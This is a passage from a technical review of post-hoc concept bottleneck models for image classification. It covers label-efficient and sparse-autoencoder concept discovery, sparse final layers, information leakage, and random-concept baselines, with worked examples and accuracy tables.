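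### Adding a few hundred human labels

Rather than tune the detector, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, return to human labels but ask for very few. Their model, VH-CBM, uses Gaussian processes to spread those labels to the other images. A Gaussian process predicts a value for a new point from the labelled points near it and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. VH-CBM measures the similarity of two embeddings z and z′ as

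$$K(z, z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z - z'\rVert^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

where training sets α and ρ. With both equal to 1, two images at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.61, and two images at distance 3 have a similarity of 0.01. An unlabelled photograph therefore gets its "red belly" score mainly from the labelled photographs closest to it. If none is close, the score falls back towards a general average and the uncertainty grows.

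The embeddings come from CLIP's image encoder or from DINOv3, a vision model trained without text and unrelated to the detector Grounding DINO. VH-CBM doesn't use CLIP's matching of images to phrases, so it can work even where CLIP fails to match "rufous crown" to the right images, provided that the embeddings of birds with rufous crowns lie near one another. VH-CBM uses class labels only to train the final layer on the concept scores.

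Debole and colleagues began with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, for 340 in total. For VH-CBM, they used the uncertainty estimates to choose which concepts to ask about. The table gives the macro F1 score of the concept predictions, which is the average of the F1 scores for "present" and "absent". CelebA contains celebrity photographs with 39 concepts such as hair colour, and the skin dataset's concepts are seven types of lesion.

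| Model | CUB | CelebA | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBo | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| LF-CBM | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Original bottleneck, 340 labelled images | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 labelled images | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| VH-CBM with DINOv3, 340 labelled images | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Original bottleneck, all images labelled | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

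VLG-CBM does well on CUB and badly elsewhere. On skin lesions its AUC was 0.50, which is chance. A likely reason is that CUB's 112 concept labels are the same for every bird of a species, so a concept layer that mostly recognises species still gets most of them right. In CelebA the classes are male and female, and recognising the class does little to predict hair colour or glasses.

VH-CBM's probabilities were also much closer to the observed frequencies. Its cumulative calibration error was 0.02 to 0.04 on every dataset, while VLG-CBM's was 0.23 to 0.42 on these three.

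It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the Gaussian process. With DINOv3 embeddings, an ordinary linear classifier trained on labelled images did at least as well on CelebA and skin lesions. Such a classifier is close to PCBM's concept activation vectors, except that its examples come from the dataset itself. Having even a few human labels seems to matter more than the method used to extend them to other images.

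Even 340 images can require many labels. Labelling all 112 CUB concepts on each image would take about 38,000 judgements, more than the 22,400 entries in CUB's species-by-attribute grid. With LF-CBM's 4,505 ImageNet concepts, the same number of images would take 1.5 million. VH-CBM is best suited to datasets with a short list of concepts that vary within a class, as in much of medicine.

### Sparse autoencoders

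Every method so far starts from a predefined list of concepts, which a language model usually generates from the class names alone. The backbone may not encode those concepts, and it may rely on others that aren't on the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts from the backbone's embeddings instead. This approach assumes that each embedding is a sum of a few directions from a large set, and the SAE is trained to find that set.

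An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an embedding a into a list of activations h, usually longer than the embedding itself, and the decoder tries to rebuild the embedding from them:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\, a), \qquad \hat a = W_D\, h$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_D is a direction in embedding space, and each activation gives the amount of one direction to add. Some versions also include constants. Training minimises

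$$\lVert \hat a - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_k h_k$$

over many embeddings. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt embedding. The second penalises the total activation, which pushes most activations to exactly zero, and λ sets the balance between the two. Neither term requires labels of any kind.

PCBM's example of snow and mountain shows how this differs from projection. Suppose the SAE has three directions of length 1: snow (1, 0), mountain (0.71, 0.71) and tree (0, 1). It can rebuild the embedding (2, 1) from 2 units of snow and 1 of tree, a total of 3, or from 1 unit of snow and 1.41 of mountain, a total of 2.41. The penalty favours the second. The embedding (2, 0) needs only 2 units of snow, so its mountain activation should be zero, whereas PCBM gave it a mountain score of 1.

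An SAE learns to rebuild each embedding from a few directions, so its activations are closer to coordinates than PCBM's scores are. But a direction that helps rebuild embeddings doesn't have to match anything a person would call a concept, and it still has to be named.

### DN-CBM: the nearest word

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) noticed that an SAE's directions are easy to name when the backbone is CLIP, because they lie in the same space as CLIP's text vectors. They trained an SAE on CLIP's embeddings of CC3M, a large general collection of web images. From the 20,000 most common English words, they then named each direction after the word whose text vector had the highest cosine similarity to it. The resulting model is called DN-CBM.

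The encoder is the concept layer. Rao and colleagues trained it once and reused it unchanged for ImageNet, Places365, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, fitting only a new sparse final layer to each dataset's class labels. LF-CBM, by contrast, needs a new concept list and a new concept layer for every dataset. DN-CBM finds and names its concepts without class labels, so the kind of leak found in VLG-CBM's labels can't occur.

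In a user study, people rated how well the images that most activated a feature fitted together and how well the feature's name described them. The SAE's features were rated as more consistent and more accurately named than CLIP's own neurons, which were named by CLIP-Dissect. Both ratings tended to be better when a feature's direction was close to its word, and some features in the group furthest from any word had no clear meaning. Low similarity between a direction and its word could therefore serve as a warning that the name is doubtful.

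Other features had a clear meaning but the wrong name. Two features were both called "bridges", one for arch bridges and the other for suspension bridges. When Rao and colleagues added the names of both bridge types to the vocabulary, each feature got the correct one. When they removed "bridge" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities known for an arch bridge and a suspension bridge respectively. The method always returns the nearest available word, so a gap in the vocabulary produces a misleading name rather than no name. One explanation for a picture of a junkyard lists "toaster", apparently because of corroded metal.

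Rao and colleagues also tested the names on a set of scene photographs with human attribute labels, using those attributes as the vocabulary. The overlap between predicted and true attributes (those in both sets as a share of those in either) was 18.3%, compared with 22.0% when CLIP scored the images directly. By this measure, the SAE did not improve on CLIP, though they hadn't trained it for these attributes.

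General features and common words work worst on specialised images. De Santis and colleagues found that DN-CBM's top two concepts for a photograph of a melanoma were "magnesium" and "ted". Like PCBM with text concepts, DN-CBM works only with a CLIP backbone.

### Bottlenecks from a classifier's own features

De Santis and colleagues' method, M-CBM, does not depend on CLIP. The M refers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a network compute. M-CBM takes a classifier already trained for the task, such as a ResNet-50 that recognises ImageNet's classes, and trains an SAE on the classifier's embeddings of the training images.

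Many SAE features never activate, or activate for only a few images. The researchers delete the rare ones as long as the original classifier still works almost as well on the rebuilt embeddings. After they also merged features with nearly identical names, the bottlenecks had 278 concepts for CUB and 2,648 for ImageNet.

GPT-4.1, a language model that also accepts images, names each feature after seeing ten pictures that strongly activate it and ten that don't. Heat maps mark the regions responsible for the activation. Half of the non-activating pictures closely resemble the activating ones, to draw attention to fine differences, and the prompt forbids class names. One ImageNet feature was named "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", and the concept bottleneck model uses it to recognise the class "bridegroom".

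DN-CBM uses the SAE's activations as concept scores, but M-CBM trains a new linear concept layer because GPT-4.1's name for a feature is only a guess about what the feature detects. To provide training labels, GPT-4.1 marks up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing the concept or not. Half of these images are chosen from those that activate the feature and half from those that don't. M-CBM trains the layer on these labels with binary cross-entropy, skipping every image-concept pair that has no label. For ImageNet, this takes at most about 2.6 million labels, while labelling every pair would take 3.4 billion.

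The SAE determines which concepts to include and which images to label, but the scores come from a layer trained on the named concept. If GPT-4.1 misnames a feature, the concept layer learns what the name describes and may lose what made the feature useful. That seems preferable for an interpretable model, because the score still matches its name. However, the training labels include few borderline cases, because the positive candidates come from the strongest activations.

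This approach depends on GPT-4.1's labels. De Santis and colleagues compared them with CUB's original human labels, which are noisy themselves. GPT-4.1 agreed with 69.5% of the human labels when it was shown a grid of 25 images along with reference images of the concept. Without the reference images, agreement was 65.9%. Showing one image at a time raised agreement to 74.0%, but labeling ImageNet that way would have cost $9,250 instead of $370. In another test, GPT-4.1 reported a concept in about 20% of the images that people had marked as lacking it.

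M-CBM's concept layer predicted GPT-4.1's labels on CUB's test images with an AUC of 90%, while the class-agnostic VLG-CBM scored 62% against the labels from its own labeller. The comparison shows that M-CBM's concepts are easier to learn from the backbone, as expected, since they came from it. It does not show that the labels are correct, because a labeller that makes the same mistake consistently would also produce a high AUC.

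The open model InternVL3.5 did worse than GPT-4.1 as the labeller. It gave more features generic or similar names, which merged into fewer concepts, and the AUC on CUB fell to 74%. Final accuracy on ImageNet also fell sharply, so changing the labeller can matter as much as changing the method.

In the nonsense-word test on CUB, M-CBM's real concepts beat nonsense phrases when each prediction used only three to five concepts, whereas the original VLG-CBM's did not. With ten or more, M-CBM was about equally accurate with real concepts and nonsense phrases. M-CBM doesn't restrict concepts to particular classes, and it spreads the labelled images across classes. But its backbone has already learned to separate the 200 species, so many different scores computed from its embedding will help to identify the species, whatever names those scores are given.

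Setting up the SAE also takes some skill. De Santis and colleagues found no settings that worked for all datasets and inspected features by hand. The heat maps also caused a few errors. For a common kind of mole, some concepts referred to skin tone, probably because GPT-4.1 misread the highlighting around the mole.

### AnyBottle: adding concepts where the bottleneck fails

An SAE can have thousands of features, far more than a task with ten classes needs. *AnyBottle* (October 2026) starts with an empty bottleneck and adds one feature at a time, guided by a black-box classifier called the teacher, a small neural network trained with class labels on the same frozen backbone. The candidate features come from an SAE trained on embeddings of image patches, and a feature's value for an image is its highest activation on any patch.

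Each round begins by predicting the teacher's class scores from the features chosen so far, using least squares. If Y is the table of the teacher's scores, C the table of chosen features with a constant column added, and W the fitted weights, what remains unexplained is the residual

$$R = Y - C\,W$$

The method picks the images with the largest residuals and compares two maps for each, one of the patches that matter to the teacher and the other of the patches that matter to the bottleneck. Patches that matter only to the teacher are "blind spots". SAE features that are strongly active there, in enough images, become candidates. A candidate with activations c_j across all the images gets the score

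$$\frac{\lVert c_j^{\top} R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

and the highest-scoring candidate joins the bottleneck.

Suppose there are four images and one class, "golf ball", with invented residuals of −1, −1, 1 and 1. The bottleneck's scores are too low for the last two images. A feature for small spheres has activations 0, 0, 1 and 1, so its score is 2/√2, or 1.41. A feature for grass is equally active in all four images and scores zero, because it can't account for differences in the teacher's outputs. In a real run on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the method added a feature for toothed chains in round 11, which improved its recognition of chainsaws, and one for small spheres in round 15, which improved its recognition of golf balls.

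Selection stops when the bottleneck's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's or no longer improves. On average this took 34 features for Imagenette, 37 for ten dog breeds, 166 for 102 kinds of flower and 447 for seven kinds of skin lesion. Choosing features at random instead raised the average over six datasets from 145 features to 231, and the images activating each feature had less in common.

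A final layer then learns to work with any number of these features. Training uses nested dropout, which sets every feature after a random cut-off in the selection order to zero at each step. For a new image, the model can read the features in order and stop once its confidence is high enough, much as Chan and colleagues' model does with its questions. It needed two active concepts to pass 90% confidence on an image of a gorilla, and 14 to reach 95% on one of a polar bear.

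Features are named last, when only a few dozen or a few hundred remain. This makes it practical to use MAIA, an AI agent that tests possible names by experiment, for example by editing an image to see whether a feature responds to colour or shape. A person can also check 34 names in an afternoon, but could not do so for the thousands of features in DN-CBM. The researchers recommend such a check because a correctly named feature may still be a poor reason for the prediction.

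The main weakness of *AnyBottle* is its dependence on the teacher. It selects features that reproduce the teacher's output, so if the teacher recognises boats by the water around them, the bottleneck will use water too. A short list of features makes such a shortcut easier to notice. The teacher was weak on skin lesions, where the bottleneck needed the most features and still scored about two points below the teacher. The method also cannot add a concept that the SAE never found, although training the SAE further on the task's images helps.

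The selection rule also favours features that closely follow one class. An SAE feature active only on golf balls would account for the teacher's "golf ball" score better than small spheres or dimples could, but it explains no more than the class name, which LF-CBM's filters remove. For tasks with many classes, the procedure may begin with one class-specific feature for each. The researchers reply that a coarse concept is a sufficient explanation when the task needs nothing finer. That may be fair for telling golf balls from chainsaws, but such a concept doesn't explain how the model recognises a golf ball.

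## The sparse final layer and the problem of random concepts

A post-hoc bottleneck needs a final layer to turn its concept scores into a class. LF-CBM's ImageNet model has 4,505 concepts and 1,000 classes, so its final layer has about 4.5 million weights, far too many for anyone to read. PCBM, LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and DN-CBM therefore use a sparse final layer, in which most weights are exactly zero.

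### The elastic net

Oikarinen and colleagues train LF-CBM's final layer by minimising

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} L_{CE}\big(W_F\, s(x_i) + b,\; y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda\Big[\alpha \sum_{j,k} |w_{jk}| \;+\; \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\sum_{j,k} w_{jk}^2\Big]$$

where s(x_i) is the list of concept scores for image i, y_i is its true class, and w_jk is the weight between class j and concept k. L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives the true class a high probability. The part in brackets is the elastic net, a mixture of two penalties on the weights. λ sets their overall strength, and α sets the mix.

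The absolute-value penalty pushes every weight towards zero with the same force, λα, however small the weight is. A concept keeps a nonzero weight only if that weight reduces the cross-entropy by more than it increases the penalty. The squared penalty pushes in proportion to the weight, so on its own it would leave millions of tiny nonzero weights.

The squared penalty is useful when concepts overlap. Suppose "snow" and "ice" had identical scores and a class needed a total weight of 1 on the pair. The absolute-value penalty is 1 whether "snow" gets all the weight or each concept gets half. The sum of squares is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the squared penalty favours splitting the weight evenly. LF-CBM sets α to 0.99, so the squared penalty has little effect beyond breaking such ties.

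### Fitting the layer at ImageNet scale

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) introduced GLM-SAGA, the solver for this problem, in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*. They wanted to make ordinary classifiers easier to debug by replacing the dense last layer with a sparse one, but existing elastic-net solvers couldn't handle a million images.

GLM-SAGA works through the training images in small batches. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all images, so the solver also keeps the most recent gradient it computed for each image. It updates the weights using

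$$g_{\text{new}} - g_{\text{stored}} + g_{\text{average}}$$

where g_new and g_stored are the batch's new and stored gradients, and g_average is the average of the stored gradients over the whole training set. As the weights settle, the new and stored gradients become nearly equal and the batch noise cancels. The solver can then converge without gradually reducing its step size.

After each such step, the solver moves every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero if the weight would otherwise cross it. If that amount is 0.01, a weight of 0.35 becomes 0.34 and a weight of 0.006 becomes 0. The squared penalty then shrinks the remaining weights slightly.

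Storing a full gradient for every image would take far too much memory, so the solver stores only each image's prediction errors, one number per class. It can compute the gradient from these because, in a linear model, the gradient is the error for each class multiplied by the image's concept scores, which the solver already has. For LF-CBM on ImageNet, the errors take about 5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, compared with 23 terabytes for the full gradients.

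Nobody knows in advance which λ will give the desired sparsity, so GLM-SAGA computes a series of classifiers. It starts at the λ where every weight is zero and lowers λ in 100 steps to a thousandth of that value, starting each fit from the previous solution. The user picks a classifier from the series by accuracy or number of nonzero weights. On CIFAR-10 with 2,048 features, GLM-SAGA computed the series in 33 minutes on a graphics card, while the standard solver glmnet took nearly 13 hours on a six-core processor. On ImageNet, GLM-SAGA took about six hours.

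Wong and colleagues found that ImageNet classifiers remained accurate when each class used only about 20 of the network's 2,048 features. To test whether sparsity also helps people understand a model, they showed participants pictures of five features that a model used for an unnamed class, and their weights. Participants then chose which of three photographs the model would match best to that class. They were correct 63% of the time for the sparse model and 36% for the dense one, compared with 33% for guessing. The features had no names, so the benefit came from sparsity alone.

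*Take 5* (2023) also fine-tunes the features after selecting a sparse set of them. This is suitable for a model with unnamed features, but in a concept bottleneck the class loss could change what the concept scores measure.

### How a class score splits into contributions

Oikarinen and colleagues chose λ so that each class kept 25 to 35 nonzero weights, because this kept decisions interpretable and accuracy good. Their ImageNet model has 34,550 nonzero weights out of 4,505,000 (0.77%), or about 35 per class. Each concept affects eight classes on average.

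Because the final layer is linear, each class score is a sum of one term per concept plus a constant. The contribution of concept k to class j is

$$\text{contribution}_{jk}(x) = w_{jk}\, s_k(x)$$

For a photograph of a red-headed woodpecker, the most important concept in LF-CBM's CUB model was "a red head", and the absence of "a rosy breast" also counted in favour of the class. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

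| Concept | Score | Weight for the woodpecker | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red head | 3.0 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| A rosy breast | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Black and white wings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| A long bill | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The contributions add up to 2.6, so if the constant is −0.2, the class score is 2.4. "A rosy breast" has a negative score and a negative weight, so its contribution is positive, and the explanation lists it as "NOT a rosy breast". Srivastava and colleagues found that such negated concepts made up 23% of the five largest contributions on CUB for LF-CBM and 0.6% for VLG-CBM. Saying what a bird lacks is less informative than saying what it has, since most birds lack most features.

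Explaining why a model chose one class over another requires comparing each concept's contributions to both classes, because a concept can contribute heavily to both. In LF-CBM's ImageNet model, for example, a concept for citrus fruit has large weights for both "orange" and "lemon". It raises both scores, so the choice between them depends on other concepts, such as orange and yellow colours.

Showing only the largest contributions from a dense final layer can leave most of a prediction unexplained. Oikarinen and colleagues tried a dense version of LF-CBM, which was more accurate on most datasets. For a photograph of a toy poodle, however, its ten largest contributions included "a marshmallow" and "a cygnet" and accounted for almost none of the class score. The rest came from more than 4,500 other concepts.

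Even 25 to 35 weights per class can be too many for a short explanation. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class on CUB, which changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions and 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% of VLG-CBM's predictions changed, because they had already trained that model to use about five weights per class.

### Scores that reveal too much

Information leakage is another reason, besides readability, that sparsity matters. Leakage occurs when a concept score, which is a real number, carries information about the class that the named concept doesn't contain.

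Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cardinals, scarlet tanagers, crows and ravens, and "red belly" is true for the cardinals and tanagers. Knowing the true value of "red belly" narrows the possible species from four to two, which is one bit of information. Suppose the concept layer scores "red belly" at 3 for cardinals, 2 for tanagers, −2 for crows and −3 for ravens. With a cut-off at zero, these scores identify the concept perfectly. But they also identify the species, which takes two bits, so they leak one bit beyond the concept's true value.

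*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this kind of leakage, called task leakage, by the condition

$$I(\hat C_i;\, Y) > I(C_i;\, Y)$$

where I is mutual information, the average amount that one quantity reveals about another. C_i is the true value of concept i, Ĉ_i is its predicted score, and Y is the class. In the bird example the two sides are 2 and 1. Scores can also leak information about other concepts, by revealing more about one another than the true concept values do.

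*Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured both kinds of leakage in four bottleneck designs. Task leakage was 0.052 for the standard design and 0.002 for an energy-based one. The lower value isn't reassuring, because the energy-based model predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. Measuring leakage in the concept scores therefore misses information that bypasses them, as in PCBM-h's residual branch.

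### Random concepts as good as named ones

Srivastava and colleagues started from a 2023 observation that enough randomly chosen concepts could approach the accuracy of carefully selected ones. They proved a theorem about an even less meaningful concept layer, whose weights are random and untrained.

Let the embedding have d features and the concept layer k rows, with every weight drawn from a standard normal distribution. Take any linear classifier on the embedding, with a class score of w · h(x) + b. The final layer tries to imitate this score using only the k random concept scores. Let E(k) be the average squared error of its best attempt. Then

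$$E(k) \;\le\; \begin{cases} \lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert^2 & \text{if } k<d\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d\end{cases}$$

Here λ_max is the variance of the embeddings along the direction in which they vary most. The error bound decreases linearly as concepts are added and reaches zero when there are as many concepts as features.

The proof is mostly geometric. By weighting the concept scores, the final layer can produce any linear combination of the k concept vectors. Those vectors span a k-dimensional subspace, so the final layer can reproduce only the part of w inside it. Because the subspace is randomly oriented, it captures on average a fraction k/d of w's squared length. The remaining 1 − k/d is lost, and λ_max limits how much that loss can affect the class score.

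With d = 2, let w be (3, 4), which has a squared length of 25. One random concept captures 12.5 of this on average. Two concepts that don't lie along the same line capture all of it, even if neither direction means anything. For example, if the concepts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the final layer recovers (3, 4) exactly by giving them weights of 3.5 and −0.5.

The table applies the formula to the sizes of LF-CBM's five models. The last column gives the limit on the error as a share of the error with no concepts.

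| Dataset | Concepts | Backbone features | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 1,024 | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 1,024 | 20% |
| CUB | 211 | 512 | 59% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 2,048 | 0% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 2,048 | 0% |

On Places365 and ImageNet, a dense final layer on the same number of random concepts could therefore copy any linear classifier on the backbone, so high accuracy with that many concepts would be no evidence that the names mean anything. LF-CBM's concept vectors aren't random, but Shang and colleagues' argument about invertible projections leads to the same conclusion for any concept layer with 2,048 independent vectors. On CUB, 211 random concepts would lose more than half of a typical weight vector.

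The theorem assumes that the final layer can use every concept. A sparse layer can't, which makes random concepts much less useful. On ImageNet, 35 random concepts fixed in advance would capture 1.7% of a weight vector's squared length. Choosing the 35 best-aligned concepts from a pool of 4,505 would recover some of the loss, raising the share to about 13% by a rough calculation.

### When even fewer concepts are enough

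Srivastava and colleagues assume that embeddings vary in all d directions. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) consider embeddings that all lie in an m-dimensional subspace, with m < d. In that case, m random concepts are enough to recover the embeddings exactly, however many features the backbone has.

For example, suppose the third of an embedding's three features is always the sum of the other two, so the embedding has the form (p, q, p + q). Two concepts with vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) give the scores 2p + q and p + 2q. Doubling the first score, subtracting the second and dividing by three gives p. Swapping the scores in that calculation gives q, so the two scores are enough to recover all three features.

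Formally, write the embedding as h = Uz, where the columns of U are m perpendicular directions of length 1 and z contains m coordinates. If P is the random concept layer, the scores are s = PUz, and the embedding is

$$h = U\,(PU)^{+}\,s$$

where the plus sign marks the pseudoinverse, which undoes PU as long as there are at least m random concepts. The final layer can combine this step with the original classifier's weights, since both are linear.

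Real embeddings are more likely to lie near a curved surface than in a flat subspace. For curved surfaces, Schmalwasser and colleagues use a version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a result about random projections that approximately preserve distances. The number of projections required grows linearly with the surface's dimension but only logarithmically with the number of features. But recovering an embedding from a curved surface may require a nonlinear final layer, so this result applies less directly to LF-CBM or PCBM.

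One experiment tested the idea on CIFAR-100 with CLIP's ResNet-50. It used random concept vectors, each scaled to length 1, and trained only a linear final layer with an elastic-net penalty. With more vectors, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a separate linear decoder reconstructed the embeddings from the concept scores with less error.

They then compared these models with PCBM, LF-CBM and VLG-CBM, which used named concepts from sources such as Broden, ConceptNet and GPT-3.5. With the same number of concepts, the models with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than those with random ones. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10 and CUB. This is strong evidence that accuracy alone can't validate a concept layer. It doesn't show that the named scores are wrong, because a correct "red belly" score and a random projection can both help reconstruct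 the same embedding.

### Counting the concepts that a class uses

If accuracy with hundreds of concepts says little about their meaning, accuracy with only a few might say more. Srivastava and colleagues therefore proposed the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of nonzero final-layer weights per class:

$$\text{NEC}(W_F) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\{w_{jk}\neq 0\}$$

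for C classes and K concepts. Three classes with 4, 5 and 6 nonzero weights have an NEC of 5. LF-CBM's ImageNet model has an NEC of about 35. A dense layer's NEC is its full number of concepts, so the measure covers both models with a few concepts and models with sparse weights.

They compare models by their accuracy at NEC = 5, because they argue that a person can easily check five concepts, and by their average accuracy at NEC values of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. To reach a given NEC, they use GLM-SAGA to train a series of classifiers with different sparsity, take the one closest to the target, and delete its smallest weights until it matches. NEC is an average across classes, so a few classes use more than five concepts even at NEC = 5.

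Srivastava and colleagues ran the same procedure on random concept layers.

| Backbone | Dataset | Random concepts | Accuracy at NEC = 5 | Average over six NEC values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 67.55% | 77.45% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | 29.52% | 47.21% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | CUB | 512 | 25.37% | 40.13% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4,096 | 18.04% | 39.63% |
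| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | ImageNet | 4,096 | 41.49% | 61.97% |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | Places365 | 2,048 | 17.57% | 28.62% |
| ResNet-18 trained on CUB | CUB | 512 | 68.91% | 73.44% |

In most rows, limiting the final layer to five weights per class greatly reduces the accuracy achieved with random concepts. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that a low NEC controls leakage, so that accuracy better reflects what the concepts mean.

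The results for random concepts in the last row are hard to reconcile with that. On CUB, they reach 68.91% with five weights per class, which is better than LF-CBM's 53.51% and only seven points below VLG-CBM. This is probably because the backbone has already learned to separate the species, so a few arbitrary directions can distinguish many of them. With CLIP as the backbone, the same number of random concepts reaches only 25.37%. ImageNet shows a similar difference between its two backbones. Accuracy at NEC = 5 is therefore informative only when compared with a random baseline on the same backbone.

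A different objection, from De Santis and colleagues, is that a limit of five weights per class also limits how many concepts the model can use in total. This is a problem when there are few classes. With three classes, the model can use at most 15 concepts, and with a single yes-or-no output, only five. A medical classifier that separates benign from malignant lesions might need many more concepts to cover all its cases, even if each case involves only a few.

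They propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC) instead, which is the average number of concepts needed to account for a chosen share of a decision. If the contributions for an image are 4, 3, 2, 0.6 and 0.4, the four largest are needed to reach 95% of the total. The model can use other concepts for other images without raising its NCC. This makes NCC a better measure of how long an explanation is, but it looks like a weaker guard against leakage, because a class can still draw on many scores over the whole dataset.

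### Why sparsity can't stop leakage by itself

NEC limits how many scores a class can use, but not what information each score contains. Suppose the concept layer's "red belly" row happened to equal an ordinary classifier's weight vector for the cardinal, and every other class had a similar row. A final layer with one weight per class would then reproduce that classifier exactly. Every explanation would be false, even though the model would have an NEC of 1, the lowest value at which every class uses a concept.

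Random rows almost never align with a classifier's weights like this, which is why a low NEC usually lowers accuracy with random concepts. VLG-CBM's results with nonsense phrases suggest that trained rows can align this way. The risk is smaller for PCBM and LF-CBM, whose concept layers are trained without class labels, but a backbone trained on the same classes can increase it.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the concept loss. The loss requires each score to contain enough information to predict its concept but doesn't exclude other information. A score could in principle encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

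Their clearest demonstration uses MPI3D, a collection of pictures of simple objects on a robot arm. The class is the object's shape, and the concepts are properties such as its colour and size, which reveal very little about shape. A standard concept bottleneck model nevertheless predicted the shape with 99.9% accuracy. It also predicted all the concepts perfectly, so measuring concept accuracy would not have exposed the problem. Schmalwasser and colleagues found a similar case in a post-hoc model. A PCBM made no concept errors on a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, but according to one published measure, its final layer still used leaked information.

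Almudévar and colleagues add a third loss to remove the extra information. For yes-or-no concepts, this loss penalises the distance between a score and a fixed target, 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. In the bird example, cardinals and tanagers would both have to score close to 3 for "red belly", so the score could no longer separate them. The method also adds random noise to the scores during training, which hides small differences that remain.

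They measured leakage by leaving some attributes out of the concept set and testing how well the scores revealed them. The table shows what share of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed, beyond what the true concept values already removed. "Minimal" is their model with the strongest penalty. Shapes3D contains computer-generated scenes, and AwA2 contains animal photographs.

| Dataset | Left-out information, standard | Left-out information, minimal | Class accuracy, standard | Class accuracy, minimal |
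|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the two artificial datasets, the penalty removed the leakage, and accuracy fell to roughly the level the concepts could support. The CIFAR-10 result matters more for label-free models because it used 64 concepts that Oikarinen and colleagues obtained from GPT-3. On CIFAR-10, even the strongest penalty removed hardly any of the left-out information. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on such varied images.

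*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a better trade-off, with less leakage and higher class accuracy on CUB, AwA2 and a third dataset. Its penalty reduces the information that the concepts carry about the image while preserving what they carry about the class, which probably explains why accuracy didn't fall. But task leakage is itself information about the class, so the penalty is unlikely to remove it. The reported leakage scores mainly measure whether concepts reveal too much about one another.

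Neither remedy is easy to apply to a post-hoc bottleneck. When the backbone is frozen and the concept layer is linear, training can only choose a direction in the embedding for each concept. If no direction gives cardinals and tanagers the same score while separating them from crows, a penalty can't create one. A simpler option is to convert each score to yes or no before the final layer. Five concepts could then produce at most 32 combinations, so NEC would limit the information as well as the number of inputs. On MPI3D, two jointly trained models that pass yes-or-no concepts to the final layer reached only 24.2%, about the same as the minimal model.

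The case for tolerating some leakage is based on such losses. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that restricting the final layer to the bottleneck can substantially reduce accuracy. When the concept set is incomplete, as GPT-3's lists usually are, the model may need information from outside the named concepts to predict the right class. This is a reasonable defence of the prediction but not of the explanation, which would still attribute the leaked information to "red belly".

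## Accuracy and sparsity on CIFAR, CUB, Places365 and ImageNet

LF-CBM is 2.4 to 5 percentage points less accurate than an ordinary classifier on the same backbone across the five datasets Oikarinen and colleagues tested, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class. PCBM's drop in accuracy ranges from 2.4 points on CUB to 18 on CIFAR-100. These drops are a better basis for comparison than the raw accuracies, because the papers use different backbones, and changing the backbone alone can change accuracy by 15 points.

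### CIFAR with CLIP's ResNet-50

PCBM, LF-CBM and LaBo all have CIFAR results on the same backbone, the ResNet-50 version of CLIP's image encoder, so they can be compared in one table. The reference is an ordinary linear classifier on CLIP's image embedding. The sparse linear classifier uses the same embedding but has as few nonzero weights per class as LF-CBM.

| Model | Concepts, CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Nonzero weights per class | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
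|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | None | All 1,024 | 88.8% | 70.1% |
| Sparse linear classifier | None | 25–35 | 82.96% | 58.34% |
| PCBM, labelled concepts | 170 / 170 | Sparse, no count given | 77.7% | 52.0% |
| PCBM, CLIP concepts | 206 / 527 | Sparse, no count given | 83.3% | 60.0% |
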